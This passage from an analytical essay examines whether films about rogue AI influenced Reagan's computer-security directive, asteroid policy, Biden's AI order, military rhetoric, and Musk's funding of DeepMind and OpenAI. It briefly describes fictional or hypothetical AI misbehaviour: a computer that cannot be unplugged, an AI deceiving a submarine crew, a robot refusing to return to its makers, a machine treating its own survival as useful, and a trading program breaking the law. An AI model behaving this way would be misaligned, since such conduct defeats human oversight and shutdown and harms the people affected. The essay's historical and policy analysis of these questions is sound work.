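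Most participants knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that start with the developers' decisions about data collection, design and release. Those decisions show how careful a builder is. If the public can't see them, it has to judge builders by other things, such as news coverage, products or reputation. The scenarios were about everyday chatbots, but people are unlikely to know more about the precautions a laboratory takes against a system that resists shutdown.

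### Outside the English-speaking world

Nearly all these polls were of Americans, who are not typical. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) compares countries by net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini averaged about +50 across Africa, Asia and South America. Distrust was almost entirely confined to developed English-speaking countries. In Japan, each product's share of users rose by 15.5 percentage points in a year, and trust rose too.

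Films alone are unlikely to explain such a difference. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* were hits around the world, so if knowing these stories determined what people think of AI's makers, opinion should differ less between countries. But trusting a brand is different from trusting the company to control what it builds. Someone in Japan may like ChatGPT because it answers questions well and have no opinion on whether OpenAI could control a more powerful system.

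Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that anxiety about AI rose even as the share of people worldwide who thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks grew from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. It would be useful to put Quinnipiac's questions about survival and company leaders to people in Japan, India or Brazil, where the public is trusting but might be just as worried about the long run.

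### Careful, reckless or neither

Few Americans seem to think the companies building AI are careful. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Such a large majority would be hard to explain if most people thought the companies already took adequate precautions, though a person who trusts one company might still want rules for its rivals.

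These polls do not establish that the public thinks AI's builders are reckless. A reckless builder knows about the danger and carries on regardless, and the polls provide much more evidence about the motives people attribute to builders than about the knowledge they attribute to them. Distrust also extends well beyond AI laboratories. In March 2026, 76 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that businesses in general were not open enough about their use of AI. An AP-NORC poll in October, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either political party to manage the technology. Many people may be applying their existing views of large companies and politicians to AI companies, much as Hughes and Kitzinger's participants did with Monsanto.

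So the most likely answer is neither, at least for the films. A pollster could check by asking the same people which films they have seen and how much they trust the builders, as Young and Carpenter did for films and autonomous weapons. If the familiarity argument appeals to many people, those who know the films best should trust the builders more.

Slingshot's respondents, who gave spoken answers, came closest to addressing the argument directly. Those who trusted Musk to manage the danger cited his intelligence and his record. Without being asked, a few others brought up how well the builders understand their own technology, and said that even the builders didn't seem to feel in control.

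## WarGames and other films that reached presidents

Unlike Slingshot's respondents, who could do nothing about the builders they distrusted, a president frightened by a film can order officials to act. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983, asked his most senior general whether it could happen, learned that it could, and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. This is almost exactly the sequence in the familiarity argument. The details match it less closely, and three later cases in which officials watched or quoted films are even weaker evidence for the argument.

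### From Camp David to a directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager played by Matthew Broderick has his computer dial telephone numbers until another computer answers. He reaches NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and connects to the machine that controls America's nuclear missiles. Thinking he has found a company's unreleased games, he chooses one called Global Thermonuclear War, and the machine tries to win it with real missiles.

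The film reached Reagan through a family connection. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote it with Walter Parkes, had served hors d'oeuvres to the Reagans as a boy at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls spotting Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway just before the film opened, signalling that he would call, and arranging a screening through her office. The Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched records the screening at Camp David on 4 June, the day after the release. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers silence at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which Broderick uses the ring-pull of a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone.

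The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war. On 8 June 1983, Reagan met cabinet members, sixteen members of Congress and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to discuss missiles and arms talks. He put down his cue cards and asked whether anybody had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he told them the plot while some of the legislators hid their smiles. Then he asked Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's link with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A week later Vessey brought back Latham's answer: "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos, studies and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security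 Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Latham had drafted.

The Reagan Library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) confirm the setting Kaplan describes. They list a meeting in the Cabinet Room at ten that morning, with Vessey and sixteen members of Congress attending and twenty minutes for open discussion. Kaplan's one error is to put the secretary of state there, when the list has his deputy. The papers do not mention the film, but a schedule would not include a digression. The attendance records fit Kaplan's account better than the earlier one by the reporter Lou Cannon (1991), who wrote in *The Reagan Presidency* that the episode took place two days after the screening, when Reagan marvelled to several Democratic congressmen that the boy "had tied into NORAD!"

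Vessey's part in the story has weaker support. Kaplan relied on interviews with participants as well as library documents, according to the extract from his *New York Times* article in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016). Anyone he interviewed about Vessey's part was recalling a conversation from about thirty years earlier, and a quote like "much worse than you think" tends to get sharper as people retell it.

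### What the film added

Experts had been giving the same warning for sixteen years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, explained in a conference paper how an intruder could get into one part of a computer network and then roam through the rest. The Pentagon was about to build ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, read the paper and begged his superior not to impose a security requirement. He said that would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers. Roberts was a builder who had read a leading expert's clear explanation of the danger, and he still opposed a precaution. He thought the Russians were decades behind, and Kaplan says he was right about that. But the networks then spread without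 any provision for security.

By 1983 the government had begun to act. Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the NSA set up a Computer Security Center towards the end of his presidency. Warner (2015) counts the American government and military among the first to warn of the dangers of information technology, in *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*. Latham could answer Reagan's question within a week because people he knew had been studying it for years.

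The film-makers had also consulted Ware. Lasker and Parkes doubted that a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone, and Ware told them not to worry. NORAD meant to keep its computer off the public lines, but some officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. So the warning Reagan got from Hollywood had come from one of the government's own advisers. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that a film had proved a more effective way of getting the warning to the president.

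NSDD-145 began as a revision of Carter's directive. In a note attached to an early draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA officer wrote that a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite the directive. The group first met on 29 August, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The officer noted that adding computers to a policy on telecommunications "significantly changes the scope" and that the NSA's role was controversial.

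The CIA's deputy director then got computer security taken out again. In February 1984 the NSA produced another draft containing, in the words of a CIA (1984) memo, "all the things we were against in the earlier version". In April, according to CIA papers, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the defense secretary not to agree to the supposedly final text.

The timing fits Kaplan's story that the film started the process, although the officer's note gives no reason for the revision. But for some months the draft didn't cover computer security, which is hard to explain if everyone involved thought the president was waiting for it. The subject returned because the NSA kept adding it to the draft. Most likely the film gave the NSA a chance to get something it already wanted, and a directive of some kind would have come anyway, perhaps later.

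The film's second warning, about a rogue AI, had no effect. In *WarGames*, the air force has given a computer control of the missiles because too many officers refused to fire them in a test. Once the computer starts playing for real, NORAD's staff can't unplug it, because if it went silent, the missile silos would launch as if NORAD had been destroyed. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD when the writers visited, liked this part of the story. He told them that the Pentagon kept pressing him to save time by taking people out of the decision to launch.

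After seeing *WarGames*, Reagan asked about its break-in. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the text of NSDD-145, warned that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals might get into American systems. It did not mention what a computer might do if the military put it in charge. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for Broderick's character, told MEL Magazine that the measures Reagan took after seeing the film put more humans in the loop, but nothing in the directive supports this claim. *WarGames*, the best example of a film changing policy, is about a rogue AI, but the policy dealt only with people breaking into computers.

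### What became of NSDD-145

Under the directive, the NSA's director would approve standards and equipment for government systems, while officials were only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private firms. Kaplan describes it more broadly, writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the United States. The signed version also includes a promise, missing from an undated White House draft, that the NSA would not monitor an agency's systems without telling the agency's head.

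Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman and defender of civil liberties, still thought this went too far, and Congress passed a law that curbed the NSA's role. Congress's auditors at GAO viewed the directive more favorably. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it a positive step and found it in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended in its April 1984 report on computer security. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) judged that the directive already served much of the purpose of the bill then before Congress.

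The committee Reagan ordered did come into being, although MEL's article reports that worries about privacy prevented it. The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee's *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987) gave federal offices guidance on securing small computers. The group above the committee, the Systems Security Steering Group, had issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Hansche records that George H. W. Bush set up a new committee in July 1990 under a directive that covered only national security systems. According to Kaplan, when intruders broke into government computers in the mid-1990s, the vulnerability shocked senior officials who had forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

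*WarGames* also had an effect in Congress. Bankston says committees watched clips from it in 1984 while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. If so, lawmakers were using the film, though perhaps only to illustrate a case they had already decided to make.

Some people go further and credit such films with Reagan's efforts to get rid of nuclear weapons. Weinberg denies it, saying that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before. The dates support Weinberg, though a loyal aide might be expected to say this. In *Lou Cannon on Ronald Reagan*, Cannon traces Reagan's fear of nuclear war to the 1970s and describes a visit to the real NORAD in July 1979 as an epiphany. A dissertation on Reagan and fiction, *The good guys win*, argues that stories were essential in shaping his vision,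 though its main examples are Tom Clancy, westerns and science fiction novels. Weinberg's denial does not weaken the case that a film influenced Reagan on computer security, where he had no settled view and said he didn't understand computers very well.

### Asteroids

David Kirby studies the scientists who advise film-makers. He uses "the WarGames effect" for their attempts to frighten the public into supporting a cause. He told MEL that the advisers on the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroid impacts seriously. In his view they succeeded, and the films even led to public hearings.

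The order of events makes this doubtful. A House committee held a hearing in 1993 on asteroids that might hit the Earth. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth, and the committee promptly asked NASA for a plan to find large asteroids that might hit us. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid about a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028, but withdrew the warning a day later. *Deep Impact* opened on 8 May that year and *Armageddon* in July. On 21 May, between the two releases, NASA told Congress that it would find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years.

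A film could not have produced a ten-year survey in two weeks. The comet more likely inspired both the survey and the public's interest in such films, and two of its discoverers, Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker, advised on *Deep Impact*. Kirby may still be right about the giggling. Officials can defend an asteroid budget more easily when nobody laughs, but that would have helped a policy that already existed, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

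The policy worked well. NASA reached its target only a few years late, and the asteroid search initially cost a few million dollars a year. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. The search had no natural opponents because nobody makes money from undetected asteroids.

### Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI already, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

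Reed was there, so the screening probably happened. The evidence that it influenced Biden is anecdotal, and Reed did not claim that the film had caused the order. He also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The White House had announced on 21 July that it was developing an order, nine days after the film reached American cinemas. Reagan asked a question that sent an official away to find an answer, but there is no record of Biden doing so.

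The order required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to stop if the results were bad. A president can quickly cancel an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months.

### The "Terminator conundrum"

In 2016, General Paul Selva, who held the second-highest post in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen when a machine that could kill also had artificial intelligence, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) pairs this with a remark by Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense. Work asked how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turn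 out to make faster decisions, even bad ones.

Selva used the film to raise a moral problem, while Work used it to describe a race. Work warned that the other side would have Terminators and America wouldn't, which is an argument for building them. Reynolds objects that this language encourages people to see faster development as the route to safety. Such language also draws attention away from duller uses of AI, such as software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets. Work launched one of the best-known projects of that kind, Project Maven, in 2017.

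A third officer, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, found science fiction a nuisance. He complained to Congress that people in the military would not believe in AI until they had used it, and he wanted them to "believe it's real and not just science fiction". He worried that they would fail to adopt it.

None of this shows that the film influenced policy. The Pentagon had adopted its main rule on autonomous weapons in November 2012, the same month Human Rights Watch called for a ban. The rule requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A revised version in January 2023 kept that wording and still did not forbid the weapons. Selva meant what he said, since he told senators in 2017 that robots should not decide whether to take a human life. But his department already had a policy on the problem, and he was using a film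 that everyone in the audience would know to explain it.

### When a film leads to action

The four cases differ less in how frightening the films were than in what an official could do about them.

| Film | Question it raised | Who could answer | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Could someone break into military computers? | Latham, within a week | A directive to federal agencies | Modest, apart from a fight over the NSA's powers |
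| *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* | Is a large asteroid going to hit us? | Astronomers, once they had searched | A telescope survey | A few million dollars a year at first |
| *Mission: Impossible* | None on record | Experts, who disagreed | Compulsory reports on powerful models | Mostly paperwork for a few companies |
| *The Terminator* | How will we know what an armed machine is thinking? | Nobody yet | A rule on human judgement, already in force | Perhaps losing to a faster enemy |

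Reagan's question was narrow enough for one official to answer yes or no. It was also about a present risk, and Latham could point to existing weaknesses. The remedy needed only the president's signature, and nobody had to give up a weapon or a profitable product. If Vessey had replied that experts put the odds anywhere from zero to 50 percent, and that the only sure protection was to disconnect the Pentagon's computers, Reagan would probably have gone back to discussing arms control.

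Fiction can influence a president even when acting on it is expensive, because a president who badly wants something will pay for it and overrule the experts. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, cost billions, and Bankston says the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired it. Fifteen minutes before the meeting at which he described *WarGames*, Reagan had met Senator Malcolm Wallop, who wanted to put a laser weapon in orbit within the decade. With the initiative, fiction encouraged Reagan to build, and the warning came from David Parnas, a computer scientist on its advisory panel, who resigned in 1985 because he did not think anyone could trust the software.

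Films that led to nothing are also easy to forget. The Reagans watched *Short Circuit* on 7 June 1986, and no directive on robots followed. In this comedy, a military robot comes to life after a lightning strike, escapes from its makers and refuses to go back. The Reagan Library list has more than 300 entries and does not include *The Terminator*, though Widescreenings' *When the Reagans screened ‘Reds’ at the White House* warns that the list is incomplete.

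Few of the conditions that helped Reagan apply to rogue AI. A president can ask whether it could happen, and Elon Musk raised the danger with Barack Obama in person, but no one like Latham can settle the question in a week. The nearest equivalent may be somebody like Hubinger at Anthropic, who could tell a president how likely it is but could not offer a solution.

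## Elon Musk, The Terminator and the funding of OpenAI

Musk says he warned Obama about AI at a private meeting in May 2015 and suggested regulating it. His biographer Walter Isaacson quotes him in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023) as saying that "Obama got it" but was not going to do anything about it. Musk may be the only source for this account. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), a lawyer later asked him in court whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety.

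The order of events suggests that *The Terminator* didn't persuade Musk to spend millions on the danger of AI, and that he used the film to describe a fear he had picked up elsewhere. He is the most obvious person it could have persuaded, because he had the money to fund research and start laboratories without a president, and he tends to mention the film when he explains why he does so.

### A conversation in a rocket factory

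In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, a British company trying to build machines that could learn to think like people. When Hassabis later visited SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Musk told him in the canteen that he wanted to settle Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind quoted in The Ringer, Hassabis argued that a hostile AI could follow people to Mars. Musk sat in silence for almost a minute and decided that Hassabis might be right. He promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

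Musk's conversation with an expert is the best evidence on whether *The Terminator* had frightened him. The film was 28 years old by then, and he had presumably known about it for most of his life. He had also thought about the end of the world seriously enough to build rockets because of it, yet AI was not on his list of threats. If the film had convinced him that AI was dangerous, AI would have been on the list. The expert persuaded him to add it in that one conversation, by showing that AI could ruin the plan for Mars.

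The Terminator may still have made Musk quicker to agree with Hassabis, through the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. This can't be tested, because nobody can repeat the conversation with a Musk who doesn't know the film. The accounts of the conversation also rely on what the two men remembered years later, although Isaacson quotes both of them, and they have since become rivals.

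Hassabis needed investors at the time. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, describes DeepMind's funding problems and reports that Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped investing by late 2012. Whether or not Hassabis intended it as a sales pitch, his warning to Musk about the technology he was building helped persuade Musk to buy a share of DeepMind.

### What Musk told television viewers

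In June 2014 Musk talked to CNBC about his investments in DeepMind and in Vicarious, another AI company. Weiss (2014) reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk said he wasn't after a return and liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on". Fortune (2017) quotes him saying in the same interview that "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator." He also quoted Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition, and said that some outcomes were scary and people should try to make sure they got good ones.

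*The Terminator* came up about two years after Musk made the DeepMind investment it was supposed to explain. He had a few seconds to describe an unfamiliar danger to people who follow the stock market, and nearly all of them would have heard of the film. General Selva used it in much the same way two years later.

That August, Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Bostrom, the philosopher who warned about good-story bias, argues at length in his book that AI is dangerous, without relying on films. *Superintelligence* came out too late to explain the DeepMind investment, but it could have influenced what Musk did in 2015, when he began to spend much larger sums. His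 tweet shows only that he thought other people should read it.

### Ten million dollars for research

In January 2015 Musk attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. The institute published its open letter about building safety into AI, whose signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk then promised $10 million for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and reports that he said he agreed with them.

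Citing the agreement of experts is close to the opposite of generalising from fictional evidence. But the experts' agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Musk was already worried. When CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, welcomed the gift, it described him as one of its advisers. The letter more likely gave him an occasion to act and reassured him that he wouldn't look foolish.

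The institute announced the first grants on 1 July 2015. Nearly 300 teams had applied, and 37 of them shared about $7 million. Some would study how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, and others how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, mentions a team that wanted to know who should get the ticket when a robot runs a red light. Another team hoped to make AI systems explain their decisions. Vanian's example is a program that breaks the law to get the highest possible return from trading shares, until somebody asks it why it is making those trades. The example is nearly the same as the stock-picking system used earlier to illustrate misalignment, and it doesn't involve armed androids.

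*Terminator Genisys*, the fifth film in the series, opened that same week, and the institute distanced itself from it. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues. Musk, who was paying for the programme, had cited *The Terminator* on television a year earlier.

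About $1.2 million of the $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that published its reasons in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The document, which mentions no films, explains that the foundation made AI risk a priority in March 2015, after studying the subject, because machines might match people at a wide range of mental tasks within the century. Its staff read the applications and concluded that the $6 million available from Musk's gift would leave good projects without money. They asked whether those projects would have found funding elsewhere. They also listed what could go wrong, including that the research might turn out to be useless or that the attention might lead to bad regulation. They complained that the institute had led them to overestimate how many proposals were very strong.

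Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and then the Future of Life Institute, also came to the subject through argument, after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Kumar quotes Tallinn comparing advanced AI to a rocket, which needs steering as well as acceleration once it picks up speed. An outsider can examine reasons like these and say where they go wrong, which is harder to do with an appeal to "movies about this".

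These funders had come to fear AI through argument and could give better reasons for their fear than Musk could, but they still concluded that it was worth supporting the companies that might make it come true. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 applications.

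### Larry Page and the "Skynet" sticker

A few weeks after the conversation at SpaceX, Musk told his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, about DeepMind. He kept bringing up the danger of AI when he stayed at Page's house, but Page dismissed it. Isaacson describes an argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of favouring his own species, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

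Musk and Page disagreed about whether a machine takeover would be bad, not about whether it could happen. *The Terminator* can't settle that question, because viewers are expected to side with the humans. Page presumably knew the film as well as Musk did. Even a builder who accepts that AI may replace people will take no precautions against it if he doesn't think that would be bad.

When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google wanted to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise money to stop the deal. In an hour-long Skype call from a closet at a Los Angeles party, he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Fortune (2023) reports that Google paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could promise enough computing power, and Musk may have given Larry Page the idea of buying DeepMind by boasting about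 his own stake. Musk had made that investment to keep an eye on the danger from AI.

Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. Mallaby describes a tour of SpaceX that Musk gave Hassabis and the investor Reid Hoffman in about the summer of 2015, possibly on the same visit. Hoffman noticed a "Skynet" sticker on a cupboard full of servers and pointed it out to Hassabis. Hassabis asked Musk to imagine what Musk would say about him if DeepMind had put that on one of its systems.

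Nobody seems to have recorded who put the Skynet sticker on the cupboard, and whoever did may have been joking about something they feared. But everyone in this story knew what Skynet was, and the sticker was the only result. Hassabis had good reason to expect that Musk would have treated a sticker like that at DeepMind as significant. *Book review* reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, citing as evidence that he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

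### Altman's essay and the founding of OpenAI

Early in 2015 Sam Altman, Musk's next partner, published a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and his post was one of the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone in business. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that it did not have to be the "inherently evil sci-fi version" to kill everyone. A machine was more likely to be indifferent to people and to wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to the way we kill bacteria when we wash our hands, without any ill will towards them.

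Altman also described instrumental convergence, without using the term, when he wrote that survival would probably be useful to such a machine even if nobody made it a goal. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a machine would be dangerous but assume that it was impossible or very far off.

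He therefore met the first three conditions of the familiarity argument. He knew the film version, thought something like it was possible, and understood the mechanism well enough to correct the film. That December, he and Musk announced OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI.

They had discussed at dinner whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by large companies or with many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because the systems would keep one another in check, and they planned to publish OpenAI's software so that anyone could build on it. Musk told Isaacson that he wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", referring to the free operating system that no company owns.

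The blogger Scott Alexander objected that month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined someone inventing a cheap atomic bomb that would destroy half the planet if its builder made a mistake. The authorities worry that one country might monopolise it, so they post the instructions to every household, and within a week both halves have been destroyed. Sharing the technology prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to cause an accident.

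Alexander's objection also shows that the plan owed little to *The Terminator*. Skynet is dangerous because nobody controls it, so having many of them would be little better. OpenAI's openness was a response to a different fear, that Google alone would control an obedient AI. Musk also worried about rogue AI, and he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly because he thought an AI closely tied to human minds would be less likely to develop goals of its own. But in planning OpenAI, he seems to have worried at least as much about Page as about rogue AI.

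### How fear becomes a reason to build

In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent dangerous AI by blowing up the laboratory developing it. Musk helped start another AI laboratory, OpenAI, although he also feared AI. His decision makes more sense if he believed that somebody would build the machine anyway.

Suppose Musk thought that Page's laboratory had a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and that his own would have a 10 per cent chance (both numbers are invented). The risk is 20 per cent if he stays out, but it appears to fall to 15 per cent, the average of the two, if he competes and has an even chance of building the AI first. Someone who sincerely fears AI can therefore conclude that he has a duty to build it.

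The calculation leaves out the effect of competition. If competition makes both laboratories hurry and adds five percentage points to the risk at each, the average returns to 20 per cent and the second laboratory has not reduced the risk. If it adds ten, the risk is higher than it was with one laboratory. The calculation also depends on Musk's opinion of his own carefulness. Page and the founders of every later company could have done the same calculation with themselves as the careful ones, but they can't all be safer than average.

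Later events fit the pessimistic version fairly well. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to race. According to *Book review*, he believed that Musk and Hoffman had double-crossed him by listening to DeepMind's plans at the safety meeting and then helping to launch a competitor. In 2022, after Musk had left, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that the incentives to proceed gradually then collapsed, and five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime."

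Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, while the reviewer doubts it and cites nuclear treaties. Hassabis's plan also had an obvious drawback, since it would have left the most powerful technology in the world with one team inside one company. But each new laboratory, including those founded by people who were afraid, gave the others another reason to hurry.

A film about a rogue AI can make viewers cautious, but it can just as easily lead them to conclude that someone will build Skynet, so they should build it themselves. James Cameron and Robert Work have described the same reasoning about weapons.

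### *The Terminator* in court

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, its co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman, and its investor Microsoft. He accused them of turning a charity into a profit-making business. By the time of the trial in Oakland, he was seeking Altman's removal from the board and more than $150 billion in damages.

Musk told the jury on 28 April 2026 that "we don't want to have a Terminator outcome", according to *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (Washington Examiner, 2026), and said he would prefer something like *Star Trek*. Asked what he meant, he said that in *The Terminator* "it's not a good situation". He also gave a new account of why OpenAI exists. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying it was because Page had called him a "specieist".

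Musk dated this insult to a meeting in 2015, but Isaacson places it at the birthday party two years earlier. Musk and his friend may have had the argument more than once. The later date makes a neater story because it puts the insult just before OpenAI's founding and leaves out the failed attempt to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. Even when Musk discussed *The Terminator* under oath, he did not say that the film had led him to found any organization.

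His testimony also calls for caution because he was asking the jury to see him as a donor who had given money to protect humanity, and fear of a Terminator supported that picture. He also owned xAI, a competitor he had launched in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suffering from "sour grapes". Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and leave that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman had just as strong an interest in the outcome, so his word on Musk's motives deserves the same caution.

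Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate about human extinction. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted to question the AI researcher Stuart Russell about it, and told her, "We all could die." She limited what Russell could say. "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case", she said, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. She added that it was ironic that Musk, despite these risks, was "creating a company that is in the exact space", and that some people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* has "eviscerating" instead of "creating", which would refer to Musk's attack on OpenAI, but "creating" makes better sense of the irony because it would refer to his own company, xAI.

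She was not dismissing the danger for resembling a film. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises and whether Musk had sued in time, and neither question depended on how likely AI was to kill anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found people outside the courthouse who wanted to discuss the danger and were protesting against both Musk and Altman.

In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk promised to appeal and complained in a post that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" (The Ringer, 2026). He was right that the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it also did not settle whether he had ever been afraid of AI. But the delay is awkward for him, because the jury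 evidently thought he could have sued sooner, and he waited until he had a competing company.

### How seriously Musk takes the danger

Musk says the danger is real. He said so on television ten years before he filed the lawsuit. When Savitt suggested in court that AI might absorb human prejudices, Musk replied that the biggest risk was that "AI kills us all".

Musk probably does fear AI. In closing arguments, one of OpenAI's lawyers called him a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That may be fair about the promises he said OpenAI had made, but other people have vouched for his fear. Hassabis was there when it started. Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023 that Musk was a jerk, but also said, "I think he does really care". Musk was attacking Altman at the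 time, and Altman gained nothing by saying this. Savitt suggested instead that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk could still be sincerely afraid of AI in everybody's hands but his own, and he came close to saying so in court when he said, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe."

His record of accepting a cost is mixed. The money he spent before founding xAI came with very different amounts of influence.

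| Recipient | Amount | What Musk got or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2012 | $5 million | A stake in the company and a view of its work |
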